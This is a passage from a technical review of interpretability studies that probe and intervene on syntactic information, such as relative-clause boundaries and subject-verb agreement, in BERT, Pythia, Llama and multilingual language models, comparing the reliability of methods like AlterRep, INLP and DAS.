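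In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) reproduced many of the 2019 results with two models that could not have been using syntax. The first was an n-gram model, which learns only sequences of up to four words. For six of the seven sentence types, it adapted more to sentences of the same type than to the other types. The second model was an LSTM adapted on the same sentences with their words scrambled. The effects were smaller than in the original study but passed the same test, which Kodner and Gupta attributed to the regularity of the templates.

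The 2021 design is less vulnerable to surface cues. Its probes had to separate "cousin" from "book" within a single sentence, so they could not rely only on whether the sentence contained "and". But a linear probe could still succeed on all five types without representing a clause, by adding together cues from a word's position and the presence or absence of "and". In the templates, the words inside a relative clause come in the middle of a sentence without "and". Words at the start or end of such a sentence are outside the clause, as are all the words of a sentence with "and".

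The effect on verbs is the best argument against such a shallow reading. The directions changed agreement in a different set of sentences, and only where the two nouns differed in number, so BERT's later layers use the information along them to match the verb to a noun. Information about clause boundaries would serve this purpose, but so could a rougher signal, such as how closely a word belongs with the nearest noun. Transfer is good evidence that the clause types share information that BERT uses, but it doesn't show how abstract that information is.

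It also leaves open whether relative clauses form a category of their own. Linguists group them with questions such as "who did the man like?", because in both a phrase appears away from the position where the listener interprets it. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) found that interventions trained on one such construction often worked on others in the Pythia language models. They also found that interventions trained on relative clauses transferred less widely than one would expect from how common relative clauses are in English.

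### Small effects and null results

A positive result from AlterRep is easier to interpret than a negative one. INLP's probes are linear, but BERT's non-linear layers may use information about the boundary in some other form. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advised caution about negative results, which here include those from the early and late layers of BERT-base.

Redundancy is another reason for caution. If a representation contains two copies of the same information, a probe may learn to use one while the model uses the other, and changing the probe's copy won't affect the model's predictions. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found signs of such duplication in BERT when they estimated how much a word's representation reveals about its depth in the sentence's parse tree. One half of the vector carried 2.2 nats (a unit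 of information), the other half 2.6, and the whole vector only 2.7.

Tucker and colleagues then hid a random part of the representation from their probes during training, which forced the probes to use every copy. They tested sentences such as "the man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where the verb depends on whether "the girl and the dog" go together. Interventions based on ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on BERT's choice of verb. Hiding 40% of the probes' input during training made the effects much larger, in the expected direction. INLP's repeated rounds reduce the risk of overlooking a copy, because each new probe has to find a direction that the earlier ones missed, but eight rounds may not find them all.

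The choice of training words also matters. When Hao and Linzen learned the directions for number from the subject's position, changing representations along them had no effect in layers 10 to 12. When they instead learned the directions from the main verb's position and changed the masked verb's representation there, BERT's accuracy fell to 7.6% in layer 12. BERT was still using a linear encoding of number that the first intervention had missed. The relative-clause experiment could have missed something similar, because its probes learned from words such as "book" and "cousin" but the intervention changed the representation of a masked verb.

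Hao and Linzen reported that the largest effect in the 2021 study was at most 35 points, and inferred that linear encodings influenced BERT's behaviour there without determining it. Their own effects were far larger, with accuracy falling from 91.7% to 15.4% when they reversed subject number at every position in layer 8. They used eight directions, and their strongest setting reversed the sign of each component and multiplied its size by four, the same change AlterRep makes at α = 4 when it flips a sign.

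So strength does not explain the difference between the studies, but two other things might. Hao and Linzen changed number itself, while a clause boundary only helps to determine which noun the verb agrees with. They also changed the representations of all the words at once. When they changed only the subject's in layer 8, accuracy fell only to 57.5%, because BERT had spread the information over several positions. Ravfogel and colleagues changed one position, so their figures may understate how much BERT relies on the boundary.

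### How far to push

If AlterRep's α is too small, the change may be too weak to affect BERT's choice of verb, but if it is too large, BERT's later layers receive a vector unlike any that BERT would produce from a real sentence. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends across a range of values. At α = 8, however, and to a lesser degree at 6, the "inside" change also raised the probability of error in control sentences, where the clause boundary should make no difference. This rise was much smaller than in sentences with attractors, but it means that part of the effect at these values is general disruption.

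With 32 or 64 directions instead of eight, the intervention affected the control sentences only when the team applied it to the word embeddings, before BERT had combined any information from context.

Many methods of this kind have the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several popular interventions push representations outside a model's normal range, and worked out when this matters. If the later layers respond only to the sign of a component, making it four times as large is harmless. If the unusual values activate pathways that are normally dormant, the model may produce the predicted behaviour for the wrong reason. At α = 4 the control sentences showed no significant change, which is evidence against general disruption but does not rule out a dormant pathway that affects the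 verb only when the two nouns differ in number.

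## How reliable the interventions are, and what later models show

The 2021 control sentences can reveal general damage to a representation, but they are worse at revealing damage to a specific property that correlates with the one under study. In the Wikipedia agreement sentences, for example, a phrase such as "with the keys" may come just before the verb. Based on Canby and colleagues' counts, the noun in that phrase is plural about twice as often after a plural subject as after a singular one. A probe trained to find the subject's number can therefore pick up the other noun's number too.

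### Damage to correlated properties

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a correlated property even when this doesn't improve its accuracy. They assumed an easy case, where some entries of the representation encode only the target property and separate its values perfectly, while the other entries encode something else. The probe still puts weight on the other entries if they match the labels of the words closest to the boundary. This is because standard training tends toward the probe with the widest gap between the two classes, and using those entries to tilt the boundary slightly widens the gap.

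Suppose the first entry of a representation holds a feature that the model uses, and the second holds the property that a researcher wants to delete. The right direction to delete is (0, 1), which changes a word's representation from (1, 3) to (1, 0). An inaccurate probe might find (0.6, 0.8) instead. The word's component along that direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, and subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.8, 0.6). Some of the property remains, and the first entry has changed sign. If the model's answer depends only on that sign, the answer flips, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model used the property.

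Further rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing. Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on four datasets, covering inference between sentences, sentiment, tweets and an artificial task. The more strongly the information useful for the task correlated with the target property, the more of that information INLP removed, until the classifier was guessing. They concluded that amnesic probing is flawed, because a fall in accuracy may come from losing this correlated information.

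The random control doesn't detect this damage, because randomly chosen directions seldom line up with a correlated feature, and the gold-label control is too lenient to rule it out. LEACE, which doesn't use a probe, can also cause such damage, because making the class averages equal also alters any linearly encoded feature that correlates with the property.

### Information that survives deletion

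Deleting a property from a model's representations can also leave behind information that the model can use. Goldberg's group had argued that BERT's output layer could not recover a property hidden from every linear probe, because that layer is linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, found a flaw in this argument. The layer computes word scores linearly, but choosing the highest of many scores is a nonlinear step.

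In their example, the data form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. If the top-right and bottom-left clusters are plural and the other two are singular, no straight line separates singular from plural, so a linear probe can't reliably tell them apart. But an output layer with four words, whose weights point along (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), picks a different word for each quadrant, and that word shows whether the cluster is singular or plural.

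BERT chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its output layer could in principle do the same. This complicates the finding that BERT predicted words just as well without phrase boundaries. Either the output layer does not use the boundaries, or it still had access to them in a form that no linear probe detects.

A choice between two words does not leak information in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this for simplified classifiers that output only two probability values. A two-way choice has a single flat boundary, which a linear probe could also have drawn. Comparing "is" with "are" is such a choice, so agreement is a safer test than open word prediction, at least in the last layer, where no later layer can rebuild the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee also covers only the sentences used to calculate the deletion and may not hold for new ones.

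### Scoring the two errors

Canby and colleagues measured both errors, using completeness for how fully an intervention changes the target property and selectivity for how far it leaves other properties alone. They objected that the earlier criticism rested only on experiments with linear removal. Those experiments also tested whether a model could learn to use the leftover information with more training, whereas studying BERT requires finding out what information it already uses.

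Their test case was the masked verb in the 2016 Wikipedia sentences. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", an intervention should change the number of "boy" and leave the number of "keys" unchanged. They used 40% of the sentences to train the probes that guide the interventions, and another 40% to train validation probes that judge the results. For the validation probes, they balanced the data so that the two nouns' numbers were independent, which guards against the mistake that Kumar and colleagues described. They left the numbers correlated for the probes that guide the interventions, because researchers cannot always remove the correlation. On unaltered representations from the final layer, the validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject's number and 88.4% accurate for the other noun's.

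The scores use total variation distance, d, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

- Completeness of a reversal is 1 − d, where d is the distance between the validation probe's output and full certainty in the new value. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after a change to plural, completeness is 0.9.
- Completeness of a removal, for a property with two values, is 1 − 2d, where d is the distance from an even split. An output of 0.9 for "plural" is 0.4 away from even, so completeness is 0.2.
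- Selectivity is 1 − d/m, where d is how far the probe's output for the other property moved and m is the furthest it could have moved. A move from 0.8 to 0.6 gives 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.
- Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, or 2CS/(C + S). It is low whenever either score is low, so an intervention that changes nothing cannot score well.

The table shows the results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are gradient-based methods that shift the entries of the representation, within a set limit, so that a small nonlinear probe outputs the new value.

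| Method | Type of change | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear reversal | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear reversal | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

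AlterRep also had the most consistent effect on BERT's answers. BERT chose the right verb in 98.6% of the sentences before the intervention and, at most of the strengths tested, in almost none after it. However, the reliability of 0.83 was measured at α = 0.1, a much weaker setting than the α = 4 used in the relative-clause study, and stronger settings generally lowered selectivity.

AlterRep and INLP used the same probes here, so the gap in completeness comes from how each method uses them. Canby and colleagues suspect that the idea of removal is itself flawed. Making "boy" plural corresponds to using the same sentence with "boys", but no English sentence corresponds to removing a noun's number. ("The sheep" comes closest, but it can be singular or plural rather than having no number.) The validation probes were trained only on representations of real sentences, so they may not work properly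 on a representation without number.

This argument also weakens the completeness score for removal. Suppose a validation probe output "70% singular" for every altered word, roughly the share of singular subjects in the test sentences. That output would contain no information about number, yet completeness would be only 0.6. INLP's 0.33 is therefore poor evidence that BERT could still read the number after the deletion, and better evidence that a representation with a property deleted is hard to interpret.

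### What the scores mean for relative clauses

By these measures, Goldberg's group improved its method when it moved from removal to reversal. The argument about missing sentences also supports the 2021 design, AlterRep, because both values that it sets occur in real text. A verb gap inside a relative clause, as in "the skater the officers ___ is happy", is as ordinary as one outside.

The results by layer are less favourable to AlterRep, which was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. The gradient-based methods did better in layers 1 to 9, possibly because BERT encodes number less linearly in its earlier layers. PGD and FGSM achieved the best balance of completeness and selectivity in any layer, in layer 4. The relative-clause effect appeared in layers 5 to 8, where AlterRep was not the best method.

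This does not refute the 2021 result, because Canby and colleagues changed grammatical number, not clause boundaries. They also measured selectivity against only one other property. If AlterRep changes a clause boundary incompletely, the 14-point rise in the probability of error underestimates how much BERT relies on the boundary. If AlterRep also changes other properties, part of the rise may come from one that accompanies the boundary, though the control sentences make grammatical number an unlikely cause. Repeating the experiment in layers 5 to 8 with a gradient-based method and validation probes for the clause boundary would test this directly.

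### Pushing directly on the output words

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, guide the intervention with the model's word scores instead of a probe. To change a singular subject to a plural one, they move the representation in the direction that most increases the score of "are" minus the score of "is". In the last layer, this direction is the difference between the output layer's weights for the two words.

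They applied the same reliability test to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than BERT that predicts the next word. On the 2016 agreement sentences, AlterRep scored 0.77 and their own method 0.87. The two were almost equally complete (0.95 and 0.94), so the difference came from selectivity (0.65 and 0.81). FGSM and PGD scored below 0.5, so AlterRep's lead over them in the final layer is not limited to BERT. That lead did not hold on the far smaller Pythia-70M, where AlterRep's reliability was 0.49, below FGSM's 0.61, while the probe-free method reached 0.89.

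The probe-free method raises "are" relative to "is" by construction, so a high score does not show that Llama uses the subject's number. The method could just as well replace "dog" with "cat", although no grammatical property separates those words. The validation probes provide some independent evidence, but it is weak in the final layer, just before the output, because a representation that records a plural subject is hard to distinguish there from one that merely favours "are".

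AlterRep learns its directions from labels rather than from the model's choice of word, so the model's response can count as a test result. The labels and the word choice were especially distinct in the relative-clause study, which learned its directions from clause membership in past-tense sentences and tested them on "is" and "are". A probe-free method could support a similar claim if researchers took the direction from one pair of verbs and tested it on others, such as "writes" and "write".

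Khorasani and colleagues also question the word "counterfactual", which Goldberg's group and many others use for altered representations. They argue that replacing one vector with another is only an intervention, which in Judea Pearl's theory of causation means setting a variable to a value and seeing what follows. A counterfactual in that theory is what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different and all the random factors had stayed the same.

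The distinction matters little for BERT's own calculations, because a trained BERT normally gives the same scores whenever it processes the same sentence, and rerunning it with one altered vector adds no randomness. It matters more for the conclusions, because AlterRep shows what BERT predicts from an edited vector, which may differ from what BERT would have predicted if the gap really had been inside a relative clause.

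### Shared mechanisms in later models

In BERT, directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the other types, though more weakly. Two later studies used distributed alignment search (DAS) to examine how far such sharing extends in newer models. DAS starts from pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". The first can end there because "who" is already the object of "liked", while the second still needs an object, such as "him".

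DAS looks for a direction a, of length 1, that carries this difference. If b is the representation of a word in one sentence and s is the representation at the same place in the other, the altered version is

b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

This gives b the other sentence's value along the direction a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. The value comes from a real sentence, so it is not exaggerated, which can happen with AlterRep at α = 4. But DAS chooses a to produce the desired change in the output, so success on the sentences used for the search is weak evidence. The direction needs to be tested on constructions or languages left out of the search.

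Boguraev and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used seven constructions with a displaced phrase, including questions, relative clauses and clefts ("it was the boy that the man liked"). They learned each direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh. They scored each intervention by the logarithm of how much it shifted the odds from the old continuation to the new one.

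In the smallest model, the average score at the word "the" was 2.70, roughly a fifteenfold shift in the odds. Constructions used in the search scored about 1.1 higher there than those left out. At the verb, the average was 9.06, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Two unrelated controls, including subject-verb agreement, scored significantly lower throughout.

As in BERT, the sharing was partial. Even within one construction, a direction learned from sentences with "who" worked less well on sentences with "what". Boguraev and colleagues attribute the limited transfer from relative clauses to grammatical differences, such as a relative clause attaching to a noun. Directions learned from single clauses also lost much of their effect partway through sentences with two clauses, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", and regained it only toward the final verb.

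DAS may have given an unreliable picture of where this sharing happens. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found that the directions DAS identified generalised poorly to sentences with new vocabulary and different templates. They instead used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one sentence's run into another's and requires no training. In Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads helped carry the information to the verb across the seven constructions, so the main conclusion of 2025 also held with a more reliable method. However, they found no common mechanism for words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negative or similar context.

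Kumon and Yanaka then amplified the three heads and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement improved only when a distracting noun was in a prepositional phrase or relative clause. These heads may therefore help the model follow sentence structure more generally, including the structure that agreement depends on.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) applied DAS to mGPT, tiny-aya-base and two sizes of Llama 3.2 across 15 languages. They tested subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender, and questions about an object, though not every language has all three. In each construction, directions learned in one language changed predictions in others significantly more than the controls did. For agreement, directions learned from "is" and "are" also worked on "has" and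 "have", which suggests that they encode more than a preference for particular words. The corresponding check for object questions was mostly inconclusive against one of its two controls.

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammars. Each standard deviation of grammatical distance lowered the score by 0.43 to 0.58 for subject-verb agreement, 0.32 to 0.50 for pronouns, and 0.54 to 1.04 for object questions. Transfer also tended to be stronger both to and from languages that resembled many of the others, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85, but these figures come from only 7 to 13 languages.

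These results make BERT's partial transfer between clause types look less like a quirk of one model or of INLP's directions. However, they concern a more direct relationship: when a DAS intervention changes number and the verb changes with it, the verb is expressing the altered property. A clause boundary affects the verb only indirectly, and neither DAS study tested such an indirect effect. The closest parallel is the three Pythia heads, which improved agreement only when another noun could mislead the model.
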